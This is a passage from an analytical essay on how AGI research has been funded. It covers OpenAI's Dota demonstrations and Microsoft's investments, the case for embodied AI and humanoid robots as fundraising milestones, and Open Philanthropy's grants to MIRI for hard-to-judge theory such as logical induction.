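Much more of OpenAI's early correspondence is public, because Musk, who co-founded it as a non-profit and then left, sued it in 2024. OpenAI published some of his emails that March to show that he had backed a for-profit structure, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported. It published many more that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), with some passages blacked out. Musk's lawyers later filed other documents that supported his case. OpenAI won in 2026 because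 Musk had sued too late, according to its lawyers' interview with The American Lawyer (2026), so the outcome doesn't settle whose version of events is right. The messages are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but each side chose which ones to release.

Appearances mattered to OpenAI's fundraising from the start. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk argued in November 2015 for announcing $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's spending. Two years later he complained that he had supplied about 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website had given nothing. Outsiders would have been badly wrong to take the announcement as a sign that rich people had examined the plan and paid for it.

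In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI should achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". It had to get the attention of talented researchers, but it didn't have to be a huge breakthrough. He was thinking more about recruits than investors, since he was providing most of the funding himself.

Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that OpenAI could produce a "conventionally significant result" within nine months simply because its people were very good. He said a result that changed the field would be harder, riskier and slower, but that he had a plan for that too. This resembles the choice in Manso's model between a known method and an untried one. A funder who insisted on the deadline would have pushed OpenAI toward the conventional result, but there is no sign in the emails that Musk's request made Sutskever give up the riskier plan.

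### What Dota taught the researchers

OpenAI's best-known early project was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The researchers started with a simpler version of the game, with one player on each side. Their program learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

The project seems to have changed Sutskever's mind about computing power. In February 2016 he had written that AI lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers played "a less important role" than the people who produced such ideas. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding more improved the program's play. He expected the five-player game to need experiments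 at least ten times larger. He also cited recent work at Google and Facebook on training a single model across many chips, but Dota gave OpenAI direct experience. The company now says it realised during this period that it would need billions of dollars.

In July Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, a plan for "the business of building AGI". The plan called for OpenAI to have the best AI results each year, grow from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and keep raising its hardware spending exponentially. Sutskever wrote that "increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results". In effect he was proposing to fund OpenAI in stages, with each year's results helping to justify the next year's higher spending. The first step would cost no more than about $18 million over a year, and he believed that the hardware for AGI would ultimately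 cost less than $10 billion.

Staging works only if the results are informative, and this one was informative about scale but much less so about generality. In the same June update, Sutskever reported that a separate project on learning new games quickly had not progressed as far as OpenAI wanted. That project was arguably closer to general intelligence but would have been harder to show to a crowd.

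### The triggering event

OpenAI planned the Dota result as a public event. Brockman first considered announcing that the program had beaten the best one-against-one player, then letting people try it at The International, the game's annual championship. He preferred Musk's suggestion of a match against the best player from the winning team. At the time, the program could beat a strong test player but lost to people who played strangely. The researchers worked on these weaknesses, which improved the program and made an embarrassing defeat on stage less likely.

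On 11 August 2017 the program beat Danil Ishutin, a well-known professional. That night Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." Brockman and Musk had already discussed changing OpenAI's structure in July, and a progress update on 20 July listed designing the new structure among the next tasks. The win gave them an occasion to make a change they were already planning, although OpenAI presents it as the start of negotiations over a for-profit company.

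The game result didn't bring in money, at least not directly. The founders argued over control for six weeks, and on 20 September Musk broke off the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. They then considered other ways to pay for computing, including selling a digital currency. In private notes from November, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman hypothesized that "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". He hoped that two more demonstrations, a robot hand and the five-player game, would make fundraising easier. Musk had warned him that donors would "run to the hills" if they heard the figure of $10 billion.

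Brockman also used demonstrations to defend OpenAI's record. In January 2018 he told Musk that the field had produced two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program. He put AlexNet and other advances that specialists admired in a separate bracketed list. AlexNet had changed the whole field's direction, so the ranking reflects what a funder could appreciate more than it reflects scientific importance.

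### Microsoft's doubts

Microsoft had been subsidising OpenAI's computing since 2016. Under their deal, OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing with a list price of $60 million. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million and hoped for publicity in return, but OpenAI used up the computing in half that time.

In June 2017 Musk phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for much more computing to train OpenAI's Dota program. Musk's lawyers say that Nadella agreed, but the technology site GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the court documents, found only that Musk came away thinking there was a good chance he would. After the program's win in August, Nadella sent his congratulations, and Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's founders, asked him to support the five-player project with about $300 million of computing at list prices. Altman predicted that the project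 would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the discussion that followed at Microsoft. Jason Zander, a cloud executive there, calculated that the deal would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract and called it a non-starter. He was willing to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense, but Microsoft's publicity staff didn't want to promote machines beating humans. OpenAI then offered to work with the Xbox division, which was interested but wouldn't pay the $35 million to $50 million required. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

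The technical staff were no more enthusiastic. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. He suspected that Altman wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind had done so. If he was right, DeepMind's milestone had influenced OpenAI's choice of research. Eric Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft, wanted OpenAI to work on helping people think. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes an email in which Nadella wrote, "I can't tell what research they are doing". He also noted that Musk believed OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs.

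The same win convinced Musk that AGI was close but did not persuade Microsoft's specialists, who correctly believed that no AGI breakthrough was imminent. They worried instead that OpenAI might move to Amazon, criticise Microsoft publicly and then produce something valuable for a competitor. According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, Nadella later testified that by 2018 Microsoft was no longer comfortable counting the growing discount as marketing.

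### The first billion

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns. The contract made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, gave it a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, and included a clause about what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI.

By then OpenAI had a more impressive Dota result. Its five-player program trained on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, and played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. It lost to professionals at The International in 2018, but in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions in a match that limited both teams to a small selection of the game's characters.

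Nadella testified that he and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, invested because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. He said this years later, after language models had made OpenAI famous, so hindsight may have shaped his account. An email Scott sent in June 2019 is better evidence. He wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he studied how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models.

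In the same email, Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they competed at game-playing stunts. He started to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. This suggests that Dota helped OpenAI get the money indirectly. The victory hadn't persuaded Scott, and he saw the value of the engineering behind it only after it was applied to language models.

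### The forecasts of 2017

Sutskever's updates to Musk contained several predictions with dates, which make it possible to check how well OpenAI's leaders understood their own progress.

| Forecast in June or July 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dota program beats all humans one-against-one within a month | Beat a leading professional on time |
| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube in September 2017 | Took until October 2019 |
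| Complete defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) by the end of August 2017 | No complete defence by then, or for years afterwards |
| Robotics "completely solved" by 2020 | Still unsolved in 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem by 2020 | Happened several years late |
| AI consistently wins programming contests by 2020 | Happened several years late |
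| Convincing chatbots by 2020 | Roughly right, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 |

The Dota forecast was accurate because the team could test the program against people every day and see it improving. They had no comparable way to measure how far they were from solving robotics. A funder who saw the Dota forecast come true might well have trusted the other forecasts too, and expected most of the predicted results years too early.

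Sutskever's cost estimate was also low. OpenAI has since committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, 25 times his upper limit for AGI hardware, although that commitment also covers serving customers. He was right that computing power would matter enormously. But he expected AGI to come from self-play in simulated competitions, and in January 2018 Brockman called this a credible path that Dota and AlphaGo had validated. The two projects had shown only that self-play could master a game with fixed rules, but their success in public matches made it easy to assume that it would also lead to general intelligence.

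### Why OpenAI moved from games to language

Altman described the change in an email to Musk in December 2018. OpenAI would hold a final Dota tournament and then consider model-free reinforcement learning "complete". Model-free reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error without an internal model of how the world works. A few researchers would try a different method on the simpler version of the game. Altman also reported fast progress on language and hoped that within a year OpenAI would have a good dialogue bot and a program that could write short stories.

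OpenAI had released its first GPT model that June. It learned by predicting the next word in a large collection of books, and needed only a little extra training to do well on a range of language tasks. Skill at Dota, by contrast, was of little use outside Dota. A model also has to learn something about almost every subject people write about to predict text well.

The timing suggests that results drove the change more than funders did. Altman wrote his email seven months before Microsoft invested, and no published message shows Microsoft asking OpenAI to give up games. However, Microsoft executives' lack of interest in Dota can't have encouraged OpenAI to continue, and Altman had reason to impress the former donor he was writing to. Language models were also much easier to sell, which would have mattered to any company that needed billions.

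Pressure from funders is easier to see after the investment. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in 2022 that the goal people mentioned most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned Musk in 2018 that building a product would take attention from research and that investors might push in the wrong directions.

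### Bill Gates's biology exam

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was harder to persuade than Nadella. In 2019 he had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of backing OpenAI. In a March 2023 essay, Gates wrote that he had challenged OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for university credit. The model had to answer questions it had not specifically trained on. Gates chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the challenge to take two or three years.

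OpenAI's team came back in September with the model that became GPT-4. Gates watched it get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and write answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it the top grade.

The biology exam was a better test than the Dota match in one important way, because a sceptic rather than OpenAI had chosen it. It also covered a skill that people use outside the exam. But biology textbooks and practice questions are widely available online, so the model had probably seen many similar questions, and Gates could not easily check how much that had helped.

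Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in January 2023. The companies had begun negotiating the previous summer, before Gates saw the exam results, and by January ChatGPT had attracted tens of millions of users. The exam clearly changed Gates's mind about the technology, but no published evidence shows that the investment depended on it.

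## Do robots and virtual bodies make general-intelligence research easier to fund?

Some supporters of embodied AI accept that a program might reach AGI without a body, but think people find it easier to judge a machine that moves around and handles objects. An embodied project can therefore, in their view, attract money by offering milestones that funders understand. Most people know roughly what a child can do at two and at four, but few could say what a theorem-proving program should be able to do halfway to AGI.

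By 2013, supporters of embodied AI were arguing that robots and virtual bodies make general-intelligence research easier to fund. Sceptics replied that researchers had worked seriously on embodied AI since the 1980s, and that Alan Turing had discussed the idea decades before that, yet the work had produced little beyond toy projects. Supporters answered that the same could be said of AGI research in general. The sceptics thought the two cases differed because embodiment is a specific approach with a long record, while AGI is a goal that people might reach in many ways.

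Even if the sceptics were right about the science, that wouldn't show that robots fail to attract funding. Researchers could build appealing robots for thirty years, and be funded throughout, without getting closer to general intelligence.

### The scientific case for a body

Researchers also used robots for reasons unrelated to funders. The best-known argument is in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that most AI programs manipulated symbols with no connection to the physical world. A program could reason about a banana and a box without being able to find either. Brooks wanted to build robots that got all their knowledge from sensors, because "the world is its own best model".

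Brooks built his robots in layers. The first layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer objects pushing harder. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry off. The second layer chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so and combined it with the first layer's forces, so that Allen wandered around without hitting anything. The third layer made Allen look for distant places and head for them, correcting for any detours around obstacles.

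A visitor to the laboratory could have seen Allen do something after the first layer was built and more after each later one. Brooks contrasted this with classical AI, where researchers had to combine many modules before a system did anything. Goertzel and Wigmore later described much the same difficulty with OpenCog. So Allen's regular milestones came largely from the way Brooks had divided the work. Putting OpenCog in a robot wouldn't have made its parts more useful on their own, and a software team can also build a program in layers that each do something.

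Brooks also thought he was tackling the problems in the right order. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish, but people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings. Language models suggest that language was indeed the easier problem, but their developers solved it without solving the harder one first.

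Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, come closer to the funding argument. They believe AGI needs a body, partly because good plans depend on physical facts. For instance, a system can't choose a feasible route unless it considers overhead clearance and how much weight the floor can bear. They also believe a body is the key to convincing people that a system is AGI. Since there is no agreed test, recognising AGI will depend on the subjective judgement of leading thinkers. Tan and Jaiswal expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until a robot has performed well in live, uncontrolled situations over a long period.

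But this would test a finished AGI. It doesn't follow that a robot makes a half-finished one easier to recognise, and a company raising money has little reason to offer months of uncontrolled testing when it can show a video.

Several years before he proposed a robot toddler, Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, called a body valuable but not necessary. He thought that a system with thousands of experiences of objects inside other objects could learn what "in" means much more easily than one that relied on definitions. Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common sense, listed 14 senses of the word and still seemed to miss its essential meaning. He expected teaching by conversation alone to be painfully slow. But he also warned that people who worked on robots tended to get bogged down in engineering and never fully explore cognition. Simulated bodies were less realistic but much easier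 to use.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposes that agents work in real software, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments take less money, effort and expertise. A team with cheap experiments can reach its first milestone before it has to persuade many people to fund it.

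Experts can also be harder on results they can see. Brooks helped found a computer vision journal in 1987 and co-edited its first seven volumes. In *Peer Review*, he recalls that reviewers were much more likely to accept a purely theoretical paper than one with experiments on real images. He suspected that many of them hadn't followed the mathematics, but they would pick apart the images. This is one editor's memory, and reviewing a paper is different from funding a project. Still, a robot's visible mistake, such as dropping a cup, may hurt its builders' case with an expert more than mathematics the expert doesn't check.

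Brooks's own layered method had trouble with reviewers, but it led to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that has sold more than 30 million units. The sceptics were wrong if they meant that embodied research had no practical results, though the Roomba is no closer to general intelligence than a good chess program.

### OpenCog's search for a demonstration

In 2010 Goertzel estimated that building OpenCog at a reasonable speed would take 33 people about five years and cost $25 million in the United States, or perhaps $10 million somewhere cheaper. The team would try to create an artificial toddler with a virtual or robot body, and then teach it. He had spoken to a number of people who could afford this and found the project interesting, but they weren't confident that it would succeed. Few of them would read his 900-page book, and if they asked an AI expert at a local university, they would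 probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away.

Goertzel decided that, unless he got lucky, he would need an amazing demonstration to attract serious money. He compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that made the world take spaceflight seriously in 1957. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* defines the term in its title as a demonstration that convinces the public and potential funders that AGI is feasible. Goertzel recognized that he would also need serious money to build the demonstration.

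*OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a draft proposal from about 2011 that later became public, asked for $3 million over four years. Goertzel and Gino Yu, of Hong Kong Polytechnic University, planned to build a system with roughly the intelligence of a three- or four-year-old. They would use the same software to control virtual characters and small humanoid robots, because virtual worlds were too simple and the robots of the time had poor sensors and hands. They wanted even a naive viewer to feel that the system was on the path to human-level intelligence.

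They planned to demonstrate an ability to learn new behaviours, and cared less about any particular skill. That was a sensible scientific choice, but learning is hard to demonstrate. A viewer can see a robot stack blocks, but can't tell from one performance whether the robot learned to do it or a programmer coded the behaviour.

OpenCog's developers had built about 40% of the design by then. If cognitive synergy holds, so that the system shows little until most of its parts are in place, they were far from a Sputnik moment. Goertzel said that, apart from the core infrastructure, they had largely chosen parts that were useful for his company's commercial projects rather than those that would have made the best AGI platform. This is unusually direct evidence that the need for money changed an AGI project's research, although the pressure came from customers who wanted working software rather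 than from a milestone.

The funding that did arrive was often tied to a product. Goertzel (2021) lists three grants he received from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund. The first paid seven programmers to create video game characters between 2010 and 2012. The second paid six to develop software for toy robots that could learn and "emotionally bond", and the third paid seven to build virtual agents that helped people choose media. All of the programmers worked on OpenCog. The robot project had one fewer programmer than each of the others, but so small a difference doesn't mean much.

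Under the robot grant, the government paid 90% and Goertzel's company paid 10%, while Hanson Robotics supplied two small humanoids, according to *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of funding links. In their roadmap, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu proposed developing early AGI applications in several areas at once, including video games. Each application could have brought in some money, but this approach would also have split a small team between products.

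In *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture* (February 2013), Goertzel asked the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, for $480,000 over two years. The Hong Kong government was already providing about $342,000 for the robot work. The goal was for the robot to score highly on the WPPSI, an IQ test for preschool children that involves answering questions, recognising visual patterns and handling blocks and puzzles. Goertzel wrote that the team would not design or teach the robot specifically for the test, which was a good rule, but a funder would have had to trust the team to follow it.

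He suggested paying half the money at the start and half after a year, so the funder could see progress before paying the rest. Two years earlier, he and Wigmore had written that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about compelling interim results. His offer doesn't show that he thought staged payments were a good way to judge the work. If he was right about synergy, the project could easily have looked like a failure after a year even if it was on track.

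OpenCog's roadmap projected full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. In 2020 Goertzel blamed the missed dates on a lack of money. He did have much less than he wanted in the early years. But a design that didn't work would also have struggled to attract money, so we can't tell from the shortage whether the design was sound.

Goertzel eventually raised about $36 million in December 2017 by selling digital tokens for SingularityNET, his blockchain-based marketplace for AI services. He was also chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, and SingularityNET's publicity featured Hanson's talking humanoid, Sophia. This may be the best evidence in his career that a robot helps to raise money. But investors were buying almost any new token that month, and the money had to fund the marketplace as well as AGI research.

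His other projects allow a rough comparison.

| Project | Did it involve a body? | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Webmind, text analysis and market prediction, 1997–2001 | No | $21 million from private investors |
| Stock market prediction in Hong Kong, 2012–14 | No | About $600,000 as a government loan |
| Toy robots in Hong Kong, 2013–14 | Yes | About $342,000 as a government grant |
| Computer vision and network analysis, 2018–19 | No | About $300,000 in grants from Cisco |

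Webmind raised its money during the dotcom boom, and the Hong Kong loan had to be repaid only if the research made enough profit. The robot projects didn't attract unusually large sums, and the differences in funding probably have more to do with the state of the market and the prospect of a profit than with whether a project gave its system a body.

### OpenAI's robot hand and Vicarious

In October 2019 OpenAI announced that a robot hand had solved a Rubik's Cube. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the achievement was turning them with one hand. OpenAI had trained a neural network to do this in simulation, varying details such as friction and the size of the cube so that the network could cope with a real one. According to OpenAI, the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. Someone who watched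 one successful attempt could easily have thought that the network had also worked out the moves, and would not have known how often the hand failed.

Greg Brockman had hoped that a robot hand would help OpenAI raise money, but Microsoft agreed to invest three months before OpenAI announced that the hand had solved a Rubik's Cube, so the announcement can't have influenced that decision. OpenAI had already shown the hand turning a block in 2018, but Microsoft's executives credited language models for the decision to invest.

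OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the announcement. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said so on a podcast the following summer. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him as saying that he still believed in the team's approach, but that some components were missing "from the perspective of AGI". The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. According to VentureBeat, he said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a shortage of data was holding robotics back.

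Zaremba found the decision hard but thought it was best for the company. GPT-3 had come out that June, and the same researchers could work on language instead. One of the decade's most famous robot demonstrations didn't keep the team open, probably because the people deciding its future understood the work and could compare it with the alternatives. Visible milestones probably matter most to funders who can't make that comparison.

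Vicarious, a Californian company, was founded in 2010 to build general AI. In 2013 it announced a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from machines. In March 2014 it raised $40 million from investors who included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. It later turned to software for industrial robots, and in 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it for a reported $100 million.

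The CAPTCHA result didn't involve a body, but non-experts could appreciate it because almost everyone had struggled to read a CAPTCHA. It doesn't prove why the investors paid, but familiarity may matter more to funders than whether a machine can move. If so, a software project can get much of the same advantage by choosing a task that people know from their own lives. Vicarious seems to have adopted robots because factories would pay for them.

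### How much money humanoids attract

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. The attraction is that employers have designed their workplaces for people, so a robot with a human shape and skill could take over a manual job without a redesign of the building. Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could generate $30 trillion in revenue.

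In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that his company, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, was raising money to meet customer demand. Some venture capitalists asked why it would use wheels when everyone knew that two-legged robots would take over most human jobs within two years. If this was typical, investors were favouring a human shape over evidence that customers wanted the product. But Brooks was competing with humanoid companies for money, and he doesn't name the investors.

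Language-model companies have raised far more than humanoid-robot companies. In September 2025 Figure, an American humanoid company, announced that it had raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, and Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. OpenAI had announced a round of up to $40 billion that March. If a body were the main thing that attracted investors, we would expect Figure to have raised the most.

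The comparison favours robots more when revenue is considered. Anthropic was earning more than $5 billion a year, so investors valued it at no more than about 37 times its annual revenue. Figure had only begun to put robots to work, yet investors valued it at about a fifth as much as Anthropic. This fits the idea that a robot helps a company raise money on promise alone, but a robot is hardly essential for that, since several software-only laboratories have also raised billions before they had much to sell.

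Governments can have reasons to fund robots that don't depend on AGI. In March 2025, China's annual government work report named embodied AI as an industry of the future that the state would support. China has a huge manufacturing sector and an ageing population, so useful robots would be valuable there even if they didn't help build AGI. By that November, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was warning of a bubble. More than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, and the commission worried that a flood of similar products would leave less room for research.

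### What humanoid demonstrations leave out

Brooks expects much of the money spent on today's humanoids to disappear. His main argument concerns touch. Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots largely on videos of people doing tasks, which show where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel. When machine learning transformed speech recognition, engineers split the sound into frequency bands before giving it to a network, rather than feeding it in raw. They relied on decades of telephone research on what people need to hear to understand speech. Brooks argues that nobody has comparable experience in recording and processing touch.

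Brooks may be wrong about how much the lack of touch matters. Nearly everyone expected language models to need some experience of the physical world, and he admits that their success surprised him too. Perhaps enough video will similarly make up for the lack of touch. But language models had the text of the internet to learn from, and no collection of data on skilled hand movements comes close to that.

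His essay also explains why robots in promotional videos so often fold laundry. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, describes a common training method in which people guide a robot through a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate them. The robots can't feel what they touch or sense forces at the wrist, can do little with their fingers except open and close them, and are accurate only to about one to three centimetres. These limits matter little for folding towels and T-shirts.

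Folding laundry is an attractive but misleading milestone because it looks like a good test to anyone who has done it. Holson has proposed 15 harder tasks that an eight-year-old can do. One requires the robot to hang up a shirt with a sleeve inside out, and another requires it to clean peanut butter off its own hand. An investor can ask for a demonstration of these tasks without knowing anything about robotics.

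Larger robots are also more dangerous. People at demonstrations often feel safe standing next to half-sized humanoids, but a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has about eight times the mass and needs roughly eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its legs can swing with enough force to injure someone badly. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot, a distance that would be hard to keep in a kitchen.

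A demonstration may not even show what the robot can do by itself. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while staff controlled much of this remotely. The robots' motors and hands evidently worked, but the intelligence on display was mostly human. A guest who didn't know about the operators could not have judged how close Tesla was to a robot that could work alone.

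Investors can ask how often a robot succeeds without help, though even a high rate may not be good enough for real work. For example, a robot that handles 1,000 parts a day and packs 96% of them correctly will make about 40 mistakes a day, which somebody will have to find and correct.

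## How has formal work been funded when it had little to demonstrate?

Some researchers who study intelligence through mathematics have found funding without anything like the videos a robotics company can make of its robot. They usually have only papers to show, which few funders can understand.

Formal projects differ widely in the milestones they can offer. Marcus Hutter and others have tried to define intelligence mathematically, so their milestones are definitions and theorems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studied how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, in the hope of making advanced AI safer. It also produced theorems, but a funder had to judge whether they would help with safety. Other groups build systems that write proofs a computer can check, and an outsider can recognise progress when one of these systems solves a famous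 problem.

### AIXI, a theory nobody can run

In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would do well in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average reward across these programs, and recalculates after each observation. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will ever finish running. Researchers can build only rough approximations. By 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues had built one that learned a simplified Pac-Man, but to an investor it would have looked like a weak game player.

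Theory like this survives partly because it is cheap. Hutter developed AIXI at a Swiss research institute on public science money, and later became a professor in Australia. He needed a salary and time, and other academics judged his work. His former student Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, which hired Hutter in 2019, so a commercial laboratory eventually paid for this work. But DeepMind had shown Google a program that played Atari games before Google bought the company, and it's hard to tell whether AIXI helped DeepMind raise money.

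### MIRI's first large grant

MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, had to persuade donors to fund it. It spent years writing about the risks of advanced AI and running conferences before turning to technical research in 2013. In 2015 it took in $1.6 million and spent slightly more. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, considered giving it about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

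Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work so hard to judge that it set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. For one paper, on how a proof-checking system can reason about itself, Open Philanthropy could find only one outside reviewer with the right background.

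That reviewer was impressed, but reviewers overall found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. Its advisers also doubted that the problems mattered much. They agreed strongly that solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That looks like a good reason for doubt, given how far deep learning has come since.

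MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, reviewers could not use the review to tell a good programme from a bad one. Goertzel and Wigmore had raised a similar difficulty for funders by arguing that a sound AGI project might have nothing impressive to show for years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal after a year. It was unsure of its assessment of MIRI's research, and thought the research would be very valuable if it turned out to be better than it looked. Some of its other reasons had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of getting AI to pursue what people value, and MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year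 was defensible, and chose $500,000 because it best signalled its attitude. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received.

Open Philanthropy expected that renewing the grant two years later would require a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the theory, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other benefit. That gave MIRI a reason to favour work that outsiders could judge. But MIRI had announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016, before it received the grant, so the grant's terms don't explain why MIRI started that agenda.

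### Logical induction and one enthusiastic reviewer

One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI published in a September 2016 paper on how to be reasonably uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the reasoner must give every provable statement a probability of 1. Mathematicians can't do this. For decades most of them have thought that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is probably true, although nobody has proved it. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI wanted to explain what makes that kind of confidence reasonable.

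"Logical Induction" uses an imaginary betting market. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for many mathematical statements, while a separate process slowly proves statements. A ticket pays 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and any reasonably fast computer program can trade. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

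Suppose each statement is that a particular digit of pi, which nobody has computed yet, is a 7. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7. If the market kept pricing these tickets at 0.30, a simple program could make unlimited money by selling them repeatedly. The prices must therefore settle near 0.10 long before anyone computes those digits, even though the market cannot yet prove the pattern.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market is possible and gave an algorithm for running it. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so they couldn't demonstrate it to a funder. Very few people could both follow the paper's arguments in logic, probability and computing theory and judge whether the result mattered for AI safety. During the 2016 review the result was still unpublished and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and one adviser, Paul Christiano,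 assessed it.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher, who had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

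Open Philanthropy relied on expert review instead of a demonstration when it funded MIRI. Elon Musk could watch a program win at Dota, but Open Philanthropy had to trust someone who understood a result it couldn't easily judge. It remained cautious. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, and it said only that there was now a more convincing case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the funder also wanted to provide no more than half of MIRI's budget, which left other donors to make their own judgement.

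A funder looking for rare, very large successes shouldn't simply average its reviewers' opinions. Ten reviewers who find a project mildly interesting may be a worse sign than nine who dislike it and one excellent researcher who thinks it is important. One enthusiast is still weak evidence, because a funder who asks enough specialists about a doubtful paper will probably find one who likes it.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.65 million more over two years, and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In April 2020 it made its largest grant to MIRI yet, about $7.7 million over two years. By then outsiders had even less to judge, because MIRI had started new research directions in 2017 and announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default, partly for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

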